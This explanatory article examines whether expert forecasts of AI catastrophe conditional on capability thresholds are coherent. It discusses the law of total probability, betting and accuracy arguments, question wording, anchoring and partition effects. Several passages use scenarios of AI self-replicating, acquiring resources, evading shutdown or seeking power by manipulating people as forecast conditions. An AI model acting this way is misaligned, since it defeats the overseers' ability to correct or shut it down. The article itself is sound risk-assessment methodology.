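# Are expert risk forecasts tied to AI capability thresholds coherent?

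## What a conditional risk forecast is and what coherence requires

A conditional risk forecast is the probability someone assigns to a harm, assuming that something else happens first. In AI safety, the harm is usually a catastrophe, and the condition is usually that AI systems reach a stated level of capability. Researchers ask experts for these forecasts because developers and governments want to estimate the danger in advance, and nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. The practice is a branch of expert elicitation, a formal method of obtaining probabilities from experts when data are scarce. Engineers applied it to nuclear plants and earthquakes long before anyone applied it to AI.

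The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains an example of a conditional forecast. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments), how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%. Their median was five times as high, 1.5%, when they supposed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses.

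A fivefold rise in risk gives a developer whose model is nearing that level a reason to pay for protections before releasing it. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the same experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

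A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for decisions of this kind. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it expects the risk to change, and tests whether its models have reached them. It ties each threshold to a response, such as tighter security, stronger safeguards, a pause in development or a limit on release. A threshold with its response fixed in advance is called a tripwire. The policy depends on conditional forecasts, whether or not anyone has written them down. For example, a tripwire at expert-level virology makes sense only if the danger is appreciably greater once a model reaches that level.

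### Four probabilities and the law that ties them

Let U be the harm, here the epidemic, and let C be the event that AI crosses the capability threshold by a stated date. P(U) is the baseline forecast, the probability of the epidemic whether or not AI crosses the threshold by then. P(C) is the probability that AI crosses it by then. P(U|C), read "U given C", is the conditional forecast, the probability of the epidemic if AI does cross by that date. P(U|not C) is the probability of the epidemic if it does not.

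The law of total probability connects them:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

To see why it holds, imagine 1,000 possible futures and a forecaster who gives C a 40% chance, and U a 2% chance if C happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. AI crosses the threshold in 400 of the futures, and 8 of those contain an epidemic. It doesn't cross in the other 600, and 3 of those contain an epidemic. That makes 11 epidemics in 1,000 futures, so the forecaster's baseline for U has to be 1.1%.

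Any three of the numbers normally determine the fourth. Surveys often leave out P(U|not C), but an analyst can calculate this implied complement by subtracting P(C) × P(U|C) from the baseline and dividing the result by P(not C). For example, a hypothetical expert might agree with both medians from the virology scenario, 0.3% for the baseline and 1.5% for P(U|C), and give C a 40% chance, a figure invented for this example. P(C) × P(U|C) is then 0.6%, twice the baseline, and the implied complement is −0.5%. Because a probability can't be negative, the three answers together violate the law of total probability, even though each looks sensible alone.

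### Coherence and calibration

A person's probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, and calibrated when they match how often the events happen. For example, rain should fall on 70% of the days to which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of rain (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*).

Suppose the frequencies in the 1,000 futures, including the 11 epidemics, are the true ones. Forecaster A gives C a 50% chance, and gives U a 40% chance with C and a 20% chance without it. A's baseline of 30% follows from these numbers, so the forecast is coherent, but it is far too high. Forecaster B correctly gives 40%, 2% and 0.5% for the same three probabilities, but then gives a baseline of 1% when the law of total probability gives 1.1%. B's forecast is incoherent, but anyone with a decision to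 make should prefer it because it is much closer to the true frequencies.

Still, B's slip does guarantee an error somewhere, because frequencies counted in a single set of cases always obey the law of total probability, and numbers that break the law cannot all match them. Wright and colleagues compare the coherent judge to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, consistent but always wrong, and the incoherent judge to an elastic one. The evidence they review gives little support to the idea, suggested by this comparison, that removing incoherence improves calibration. In a 1988 experiment, probabilities calculated from simpler judgements by the rules of probability were no better calibrated than probabilities people gave directly. Neither that experiment nor another in 1994 found any relation between people's coherence and their calibration.

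Coherence matters partly because there is little else to check in forecasts of AI catastrophes. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of rainy and dry days, but 2028 will happen only once. Wright and colleagues conclude that where feedback is missing and no outside standard exists, an analyst can only make sure that the judgements are coherent. A forecaster who passes this check may or may not resemble A, but a failure proves, before the event, that at least one of the numbers is wrong. There are also two classic arguments that incoherence is a fault in itself.

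### The betting argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, tied probabilities to bets. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance should consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens, and be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. For a conditional probability, the bet is known as a called-off bet. The buyer of a called-off bet on U given C collects the payout if both happen, loses the price if C happens without U, and gets the price back if C does not happen.

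The expert in the earlier example gave a baseline of 0.3%, a conditional forecast of 1.5% and a 40% chance for C. A bookmaker who knows nothing about epidemics beyond these numbers proposes three deals. The expert buys a $1,000 called-off ticket on U given C for $15, sells a $1,000 ticket on U for $3, and buys a $15 ticket on C for $6. Each price is exactly fair by the expert's own probabilities. The expert's gains and losses are as follows.

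| What happens | Called-off bet on U given C | Ticket sold on U | Ticket bought on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and U | +$985 | −$997 | +$9 | −$3 |
| C without U | −$15 | +$3 | +$9 | −$3 |
| U without C | $0 | −$997 | −$6 | −$1,003 |
| Neither | $0 | +$3 | −$6 | −$3 |

The expert loses in every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how to split the called-off ticket in two, which shows where the mistake is. The ticket is equivalent to a $1,000 ticket on "C and U", worth $6 by the expert's numbers, plus a $15 ticket on "not C", worth $9. The $15 tickets on C and "not C" cancel out, because together they cost $15 and always pay $15. The expert has therefore paid $6 for a ticket on "C and U" and sold a ticket on U for $3, even though the ticket on U pays whenever the other does and also when U happens without C.

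The argument rests on three premises. First, the expert must find either side of a bet acceptable when its price matches the probability they assign. Second, bets that are acceptable singly must be acceptable together. This can fail, since a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 gambles but not both. Third, being open to a sure loss must count as a fault in the person's opinions. The argument also needs a theorem that Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. It shows that if a person's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without this theorem, coherent people might be just as exposed to a sure loss, and the argument would give no reason to be coherent.

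### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that losing money is an odd reason to believe one thing and not another. He argued from accuracy instead, building on a result of de Finetti's about penalties for bad forecasts. Accuracy can be measured with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the truth value of the proposition, which is 1 if true and 0 if false, so lower scores are better. Joyce's example is a person who gives 0.6 to a proposition and 0.2 to its negation. The score is 0.10 if the proposition is true and 0.50 if it is false. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to one as coherence requires, would have scored better in both cases, at 0.09 and 0.49.

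Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every possible case. If a set is already coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case.

The proof is geometric, and the expert from the betting table, who is committed to 0.6% for "C and U" and 0.3% for U, illustrates it. These two probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The two events have only three possible outcomes: neither happens, U happens alone, or both happen. These outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the points in it. The expert's point lies just outside. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, which is 0.45% for both events, brings it closer to all three corners. The penalty is the squared distance to the corner that occurs,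 so the new forecast gets a lower penalty whatever happens. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure, called a Bregman divergence, and the same argument holds.

The guaranteed gain can be very small, though. This expert's total squared penalty falls by 0.0000045 if neither event happens or if both do, and by about 0.003 if the epidemic comes without C. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the original numbers was wrong. It shows only that *some* coherent set scores better than the incoherent one, so other coherent forecasts can still score worse. Forecaster A's coherent 30%, for example, would score far worse than B's incoherent 1% in each of the 989 futures without an epidemic.

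The argument assumes that accuracy is the goal and that nobody should keep a set of forecasts when another is sure to be more accurate. Predd and colleagues also require the scoring rule to be continuous and "proper", which means that people minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty is the plain gap, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47. Reporting 0.65 then gives the lower expected penalty, so the rule is not proper and the theorem does not cover it. The main result of Predd and colleagues also assumes that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens that assumption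 considerably.

Joyce had earlier started from a different list of axioms about measuring accuracy. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objected that two of them are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Predd and colleagues do not rely on that list, but a sceptic can still ask why accuracy has to be measured by a proper rule.

Their theorem concerns plain events, but the forecasts here are conditional. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) extends the result to conditional probabilities. In de Finetti's version, a conditional forecast receives no penalty if its condition fails, just as a conditional bet is called off. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2023) shows that the betting test and the penalty test are equivalent for both plain and conditional forecasts.

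### Experts who are vague and do not bet

The main objection to the betting argument is that it doesn't describe real forecasters. A virologist who writes down 1.5% may only mean "one or two per cent", and nobody is offering her bets on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts most of this objection. An incoherent person can decline to bet, never meet a bookmaker clever enough to profit, or happen to take the winning side of the same bets. The argument therefore fails as a warning that incoherent people will lose money.

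Ramsey seems to have meant something else by it. On his account, a person whose degrees of belief break the rules will choose differently depending on how someone presents the options, and the sure loss only dramatises this. The encyclopedia accepts a version of that reading, provided that the beliefs guide the person's evaluation of options. (It does not conclude that every incoherent person is irrational. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof, and is less than certain of it, breaks the rules too.)

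Risk forecasts easily meet the proviso, because somebody intends to act on the numbers even if the expert never does. For example, a developer that tolerates a 0.5% annual chance of the epidemic would go ahead if it used the expert's baseline of 0.3%. It would stop if it instead multiplied 40% by 1.5%, which gives a risk of at least 0.6%. Its decision would depend on which of the expert's forecasts it used, even though the expert's opinion was the same in both cases.

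De Finetti defended using exact probabilities for vague beliefs by comparing probabilities to other measured quantities, as Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) recount in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. A physicist treats a length as exact even though the instrument is imprecise, and the probabilist likewise replaces a vague state of mind with that of a fictitious agent who has no trouble grading beliefs. De Finetti admitted that feelings are much harder to measure than lengths. In later work with the statistician Leonard Savage, he also conceded that nobody would accept all the bets the theory requires, so the bets define an ideal rather than predict behaviour.

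De Finetti and Savage went further and argued that a person does better with one number than with a range. In their example, with the currency updated by Vicig and Seidenfeld, a buyer chooses among 200 tickets on and against an event. A buyer who uses a probability of 0.63 ends up 90 euros richer, whether or not the event happens, than one who uses a range from 0.53 to 0.73. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the example assumes the buyer with a range follows a foolish rule of refusing every ticket that isn't clearly favourable by itself. A sensible buyer with the same range would never choose a bundle of tickets when another bundle was sure to pay more. They seem to be right, so an expert does nothing wrong merely by giving a range.

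Ranges satisfy the law of total probability if at least one combination of exact values within them does, so they satisfy it more easily than exact forecasts, but they can still violate it. Suppose an expert gives C a 30% to 50% chance, and the epidemic a 1% to 2% chance if C happens. The chance that both happen is then at least 0.3%, and the baseline chance of the epidemic can't be lower than that. Every value in a baseline range of 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore too low.

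## Wording the condition the expert is asked to suppose

The law of total probability applies only if C means the same event in every probability. An expert who pictures a modest laboratory result when estimating P(C), and a rogue AI when estimating P(U|C), can give inconsistent estimates even though each is reasonable on its own. Two experts can also seem to disagree about how dangerous a capability is because they imagined different events.

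The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2023, when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, and eleven were "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or other researchers familiar with AI. Over eight weeks they debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also estimated what that chance would be if other events happened first.

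One of these events concerned self-replication. For it to occur, an evaluator had to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, acquire the resources they needed, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evaluator could be ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a project with similar aims.

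Supposing this, the skeptic with the median update moved from 0.1% to 0.25%, and the concerned participant with the median update moved from 22.9% to 30.5%. The median conditional forecasts were 1% for skeptics and 25% for concerned participants. These can differ from the first figures because the person with the median update need not have the median forecast. Individual updates varied much more. Two skeptics rose to 5%, one of them from 0.02%. Five concerned participants rose by between 5 and 20 percentage points, but another fell from 25% to 17%, and one, whom the report calls Ume, fell from 60% to 3%.

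### Choices within a single condition

The organisers defined C as evaluators concluding that a model had the three abilities, and evaluators could apply their own standard of what counted as effective. A model might therefore have all three abilities without anyone finding out, or an evaluator might announce them on weak evidence. Ume gave C only a 6% chance, and doubted that anyone would think it wise to test such abilities in a sufficiently open environment. Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that the event had technically occurred. Blake, another skeptic, gave C a 15% chance but would have gone "far, far lower" if a model had to do these things unprompted in the real world. The experts were partly forecasting how evaluators would behave, and their forecasts would depend less on this if C specified a named test with a fixed pass mark.

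Participants spent about ten minutes on an earlier version that named only ARC Evals. They spent about an hour on the later version, to which the organisers had added similar projects, which should make C more likely, and rules about realistic testing, which should make it less likely. The concerned group's median for C fell from 40% to 25%. Its median conditional forecast rose from 20% to 25%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.25% to 1%. The extra time may explain some of these changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the shifts are large for what the organisers regarded as nearly the same question.

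The deadline matters because an early crossing would be evidence about the pace of AI. Xander, a concerned participant, started from 35% and added ten percentage points for "shorter timelines". The deadline also determines what "not C" means. If evaluators first find the abilities in 2031, C is false even though the capability arrived only a year late. P(U|not C) therefore covers futures in which AI crosses the threshold soon after the deadline as well as futures in which it never does. The concerned group's median for P(U|not C) was 22.78%, slightly below their initial baseline of 25%.

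The condition also leaves open how far past the threshold the models are. James, a skeptic, pointed out that they might have the three abilities "but only barely". Kim, the skeptic who went from 0.02% to 5%, said that much depended on whether the result was real or a model had merely passed some researchers' toy test. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that participants may have filled such gaps with their own expectations. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will tend to picture models with alarming abilities, while someone who doesn't will picture models that only technically meet the criteria.

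The effect can be large. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 1% after a bare crossing and 10% after a wide one. The first thinks nine crossings in ten would be bare, so gives a conditional forecast of 1.9%. The second thinks nine in ten would be wide, so gives 9.1%. Their forecasts differ almost fivefold, although they agree on how dangerous each kind of crossing is.

Assuming safeguards also changes forecasts, and lowered the experts' median in the biosecurity survey by about two thirds. The self-replication question didn't specify any safeguards and, as James noted, models could show the abilities in a test without operating outside testing. One forecaster might therefore imagine a model confined to its developer's computers, while another imagines one that anyone can download.

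James also expected a positive finding to make people work harder on guardrails and on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Riley, from the concerned group, thought it would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know which would matter more. A forecast that assumes a response holds only if the response happens. If a developer sees a low P(U|C), concludes that the threshold is harmless and does nothing, it removes the reason the forecast was low.

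*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), also written for the institute, includes the developers' response in one of its conditions. That condition is met only if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI costing more than $5 million after it seeks power, for example by taking control of financial accounts or manipulating people. The AI's behaviour is alarming, but it is reassuring that the developers notice and act, and a single forecast can't separate the two.

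### What C would cause and what C would reveal

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which they acknowledge could be read in two ways. On the causal reading, the forecaster imagines making the condition true while leaving everything else alone, and asks what difference it makes. On the evidential reading, the forecaster imagines learning that the condition is true, and asks what that reveals about the world as well as what it would cause. Based on participants' explanations, the organisers believe that most participants used the evidential reading.

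The two can point in opposite directions. The report's example is a set of AI regulations, which might reduce the risk but which a government might pass only because AI had become alarming. In an invented version with 1,000 possible futures, an AI treaty halves the risk wherever countries sign it.

| Kind of future | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is alarming, treaty | 160 | 16 |
| AI is alarming, no treaty | 40 | 8 |
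| AI is not alarming, treaty | 40 | 1 |
| AI is not alarming, no treaty | 760 | 38 |

Countries sign the treaty in 200 of the 1,000 futures, and 17 of those 200 end in catastrophe, so P(U|C) is 8.5%. Of the 800 futures without a treaty, 46 end in catastrophe, or 5.75%. News of a treaty should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate above the 6.3% baseline, because countries mostly sign when AI is alarming. Yet imposing the treaty in all 1,000 futures would leave only 40 catastrophes, or 4%, while removing it from all of them would leave 80, or 8%.

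The law of total probability uses the evidential numbers, and so does the called-off bet, which pays if C and U both happen, whatever caused them. With these numbers, 20% × 8.5% plus 80% × 5.75% gives the correct baseline of 6.3%. A forecaster who read both conditional questions causally would answer 4% and 8%, and the same calculation would give 7.2%. An analyst would then call the forecaster incoherent, although the mismatch came only from the ambiguous question.

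Both readings are valid, but they suit different decisions. A developer that has just found that its model is over a threshold needs to know how worried to be, and should use everything the discovery reveals. A developer still deciding whether to give a model the ability needs to know how much danger the ability would add, and a low evidential forecast could mislead it badly. For example, if only careful developers ever cross the threshold, a crossing is a reassuring sign, but crossing it would not make a careless developer safer.

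Much of the disagreement over self-replication was about what a positive finding would reveal. Gus, a skeptic, took it as a sign that developers were building systems that are hard to control, and raised the forecast from 0.5% to 5%. Zoe, from the concerned group, would have worried a bit less, because it would show that people were evaluating models well.

Ume gave a more elaborate reason for dropping from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that an aligned system would demonstrate all three abilities harmlessly. A misaligned one would have to be capable enough to evade shutdown but not to start a catastrophe, and foolish enough to reveal itself when it had little chance of taking over. Ume thought this combination unlikely, so most of the 6% chance of C came from futures with an aligned system. The organisers' rules weaken this argument, because they also accepted tests that closely simulate real-world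 conditions. Evaluators could find the abilities in such tests without giving a misaligned system any chance to take over.

### The growth question and opposite updates

The participants were more evenly split on economic growth. The condition was that in some year up to 2070, the world economy would be more than 15% larger than in any previous year. Supposing this, ten of the 22 participants raised their forecast of catastrophe, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Five of the concerned participants raised their forecasts and six lowered them, while five skeptics raised theirs, two lowered them and four left them unchanged.

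Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, gave very different answers. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with the growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that economically useful AI and world-ending AI probably have a lot in common. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. The question's rules excluded production by AI that humans do not control, so she reasoned that growth meeting the condition would show that people had found a way to control very powerful AI. A later catastrophe would then require some further system to escape the methods that had worked before.

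Vincent's explanation doesn't mention the rule about control. If he overlooked it, he and Stella were supposing different events. If he took it into account, they disagree about whether control of early systems would carry over to later ones. (Vincent's words and numbers also fit together poorly. He called catastrophe "somewhat more likely but not dramatically so" given the growth, yet his forecast with it was more than four times his forecast without it.)

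The next table shows their forecasts alongside the self-replication forecasts of Ume and of Yael, another concerned participant. Ume's figure for P(U\|not C) and the baselines for Vincent and Stella follow from their other answers.

| Forecaster and condition | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Baseline P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael, self-replication | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Ume, self-replication | 6% | 3% | 64% | 60% |
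| Vincent, growth | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella, growth | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

All four are coherent. The baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them. Anyone who would be more worried than their baseline if C held, like Yael and Vincent, must therefore be less worried if it didn't, and the reverse is true for anyone C would reassure, like Ume and Stella. The direction depends on the kind of future the person expects C to come with, not on the rules of probability. At most one of two conflicting views about those futures can be right, but a test of coherence, like the one the organisers ran on every participant's answers, can't show which.

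Xander's answer shows a different problem with the wording. He would have lowered his estimate to about 25% given the growth, because the growth would mean that very powerful AI existed and had not killed everyone within that year. The catastrophe could happen at any time before 2100, and the growth at any time up to 2070. An early catastrophe would probably prevent the growth, so supposing C partly means supposing that humanity has already survived some of the danger.

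### Designs from climate science and air pollution

Climate scientists have also faced the problem of bare and wide crossings. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 experts about five large changes, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They defined three bands of warming relative to 2000 (below 2 °C, from 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C) and showed each as a corridor of possible temperatures up to 2200. They then asked for a separate probability in each band, rather than asking what would happen "if the world warms".

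The questions also specified other assumptions. Farmers and loggers can destroy the Amazon without any warming, so the experts had to assume that long-run deforestation would not exceed 20% of the current forest. Amazon dieback meant that at least half of the forest's area turned into another kind of vegetation. Because ice sheets take centuries to melt, the experts gave the probability of *triggering* a change, meaning starting it or making it inevitable, and did not have to say when it would finish.

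Experts could answer with a range, and a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Some of this width may come from the question rather than from scientific uncertainty, since a single corridor contains many possible warming paths. The experts also had to decide for themselves how temperatures would change after 2200, which matters for ice sheets.

The ranges were still informative at the lower end. Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4 °C and at least 0.56 above 4 °C. Those figures come from a deliberately cautious weighting of the experts, and weighting them equally gave 0.36 and 0.69. A policymaker could learn from these lower bounds that the risk was substantial and rose with warming, but the upper bounds were 1 in both bands, so they didn't rule out any probability,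 however high.

The same experts estimated how one change would affect the probability of another. Kriegler and colleagues say they wanted estimates of cause and effect, not correlation. But they also say they asked what experts would estimate if they *learned* that another tipping point had been triggered, which invites the evidential reading. For example, learning that Greenland's ice was doomed would suggest that warming was near the top of its band, which would make other changes more likely even if the ice had no effect on them.

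Doubt about causation was also an issue when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consulted experts on fine particles in the air for a 2006 report. The agency wanted to know how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. Avoided deaths made up 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in its earlier studies of the Clean Air Act. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact of Changes in Ambient Fine Particulate Matter* (Roman et al., 2008) puts the share at up to 90% in the EPA's analyses of proposed air regulations. A misunderstanding about the relationship between fine particles and deaths could therefore distort almost the whole estimate of benefits.

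The EPA's appendices split the question by population: the people in the original health studies, the US population of 2005, and the US population at some future time. They list different uncertainties for each. For the people in the studies, these include whether particles cause the deaths at all and whether they are harmless below some level. For the future population, the appendices add changes in housing, air conditioning and regulation.

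An expert can treat doubt about causation in two ways. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that particles cause deaths, and that if they do, a certain cut in pollution would reduce deaths by 1%. She can include that doubt in her estimate and report an expected reduction of 0.8%, or she can report the 80% and the 1% separately. Either is fine if everyone knows which she has done. Otherwise, an analyst might take the 1% as the complete answer and overstate the benefit, or multiply the 0.8% by 80% again and get 0.64%, which is too low.

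AI thresholds involve the same kind of doubt. A virologist may believe that step-by-step laboratory help would greatly raise the risk of an epidemic, but doubt that a model with a high score on a virology test could provide it. Experts who agree will give different numbers if only some of them include that doubt in P(U|C). It seems better for a developer if experts state the doubt separately, because the developer can then update that part alone when someone runs a trial with real novices.

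### Rewriting a threshold question

Suppose a survey asks, "How likely is a catastrophe if AI becomes able to replicate itself?" The outcome first needs a definition and dates. The survey's designers could define "catastrophe" as "more than a million deaths caused by AI systems acting against their developers' instructions" and choose a panel in advance to settle disputes. If the deadline for AI to become able to replicate itself is the end of 2028, they could count deaths from 2029 to 2033, so that the harm being forecast can't come before the condition.

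A condition such as "becomes able to replicate itself" needs a measurement. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a concrete condition, which is met if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. For self-replication, the measurement could be a METR test in which a model must copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control and keep a copy running for seven days while a team tries to shut it down.

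Making a condition precise enough to measure can mean asking about an event other than the one that worries people. Both groups in the 2023 study thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Yet a question that required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency would not have changed the forecast of the median person in either group. Ume thought such demonstrations would not be very difficult to produce. Researchers can check for this mismatch by asking a few experts in a pilot survey why their forecasts did or didn't move.

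The survey can use bands, as the climate study did, to separate narrow crossings of the threshold from wide ones. If a model makes 20 attempts at the test, one version of the question can suppose that the best model succeeded 10 to 15 times, and another that it succeeded 16 or more times. The law of total probability still applies, with one term for each band and one for everything else, including the possibility that METR never runs the test.

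Experts need to share an assumption about safeguards, for example that no developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its strongest model before 2029. The survey should state this assumption at the start so that it applies to every question. If it appeared only in the conditional question, P(C) and P(U|C) would refer to different events. Because the assumption ends in 2029, experts can still predict how companies and governments would respond to the result, and the question should include instructions to do so and to use the evidential reading. The lower-band version then reads as follows.

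> Assume throughout this survey that no developer publishes the weights of its strongest model before 2029. Suppose METR reports by 31 December 2028 that the best model it tested passed the seven-day replication test in 10 to 15 of 20 attempts. Take into account everything you would infer about the world from this report, and how companies and governments would respond. What is the probability that, between 2029 and 2033, AI systems acting against their developers' instructions cause more than a million deaths?

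Survey designers can get the baseline by deleting the second and third sentences, and P(C) by asking how likely the event in the second sentence is. If the developer also wants to know how much danger the ability itself would add, it needs another question, in which experts are asked to suppose that a model gains the ability while everything else stays as they now expect. An analyst should not use that answer in the law of total probability, because it would cause the same false alarm as the 4% and 8% in the treaty example.

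## Getting the numbers without anchoring them

Surveys often ask for the baseline forecast first and the conditional forecast second. For example, an expert might estimate how likely an epidemic is overall, then how likely it would be if AI matched a team of virologists. To answer the second question, she adjusts her first estimate upward until it seems reasonable. Psychologists call this reliance on an earlier number anchoring, and it tends to leave the second answer too close to the first.

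Suppose she would have said 5% if asked about the virology scenario alone. With a baseline of 0.3% in front of her, she may say 1.5% because that already feels like a dramatic increase. The developer then sees a fivefold rise in risk, when her unanchored answer would have implied a nearly seventeenfold rise. Reversing the questions doesn't solve this, because seeing 5% first would pull her baseline up. In either order, anchoring pushes the relative risk (the conditional forecast divided by the baseline) towards 1, so the threshold looks less important than she thinks it is, though her answers may still be coherent.

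Starting from the baseline can be reasonable, though, and good forecasters often begin with how frequently something has happened and then adjust. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built this into their method for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They first estimate a figure for each step of a cyberattack without AI, mainly from historical data. Then they ask experts what that figure would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts see the historical rates as they answer, because those rates are evidence. But when an expert's answer is close to the baseline, we can't tell from the answer whether the expert had good reasons to stay there or stopped adjusting too soon.

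Murray and colleagues checked whether a reviewer would accept bad numbers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and sent all twelve, with explanations, to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. That is encouraging, but he was only one person, and spotting someone else's false estimate is probably easier than noticing that one's own hasn't moved far enough.

Conditional questions are also harder than other questions. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *In What Sense is P(A|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?*, showed 60 students sets of 20 computer-generated sweets that varied in colour and shape, one sweet at a time, and asked for percentages after each set. The typical error was about 8 percentage points for conditional questions ("what share of the circles are red?"), compared with 4 to 5 points for questions about one feature or about both together. If P(C) is 40%, an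 analyst gains no accuracy by asking instead for the probability that C and U both happen and dividing by P(C), because the division turns an error of 4 points into 10.

### How the list of possibilities changes the answer

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might say there is about a 1 in 2 chance that Sunday will be hotter than any other day that week, because either it will be or it won't. If asked instead for the chance that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, the same person may think of seven possible days and answer closer to 1 in 7. This effect, in which the answer depends on how a question divides up the possibilities, is called partition dependence.

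The possibilities a question suggests can shift people's estimates even when they have relevant evidence. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, describe a 2003 experiment in which people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% among people whose question suggested two possibilities, and 23% among those whose question suggested one candidate among many. Each group had only about 30 or 40 people. When Ding and Feldman repeated that experiment and three related ones with 603 Americans, they mostly found the same effect, but it was weaker and didn't reliably carry over to choices between bets.

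Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people begin by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in people's lower and upper probabilities, so letting people answer with a range doesn't remove it.

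A rough model treats the stated probability as a weighted average of the person's own view and the equal share. For a yes-or-no question about a rare harm, the equal share is 50%, so even a tiny weight on it can distort the forecast substantially. If an expert's own view is 0.3% for the baseline and 1.5% for the conditional forecast, and the equal share gets a weight of 1%, she will state about 0.8% and 2%. Her baseline has more than doubled, and the relative risk has fallen from 5 to 2.5. The difference between her two forecasts has barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.19 percentage points, because the equal share added the same half a point to both. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to look for ways to reduce partition dependence.

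Carelessness also pushes small probabilities up. An expert who would say 0.3% after careful thought can err upwards by several percentage points, but downwards by only 0.3 points. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and reviews evidence that people overestimate rare events.

Partition dependence is a drawback of the bands recommended earlier for separating narrow crossings of a threshold from wide ones. Suppose an expert thinks each of two bands has a 10% chance, and this time gives the equal share a weight of 25%. If the survey options are the two bands and "neither", she will give the bands 32% in total. If the only options are that AI will or won't cross the threshold, she will give crossing 27.5%. Adding more bands would raise P(C) further.

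In a related effect called unpacking, people give a cause more probability when a question describes it than when they have to think of it themselves. In a well-known example reported by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average, but their figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A description can remind people of something they had overlooked, so the larger figure isn't necessarily worse.

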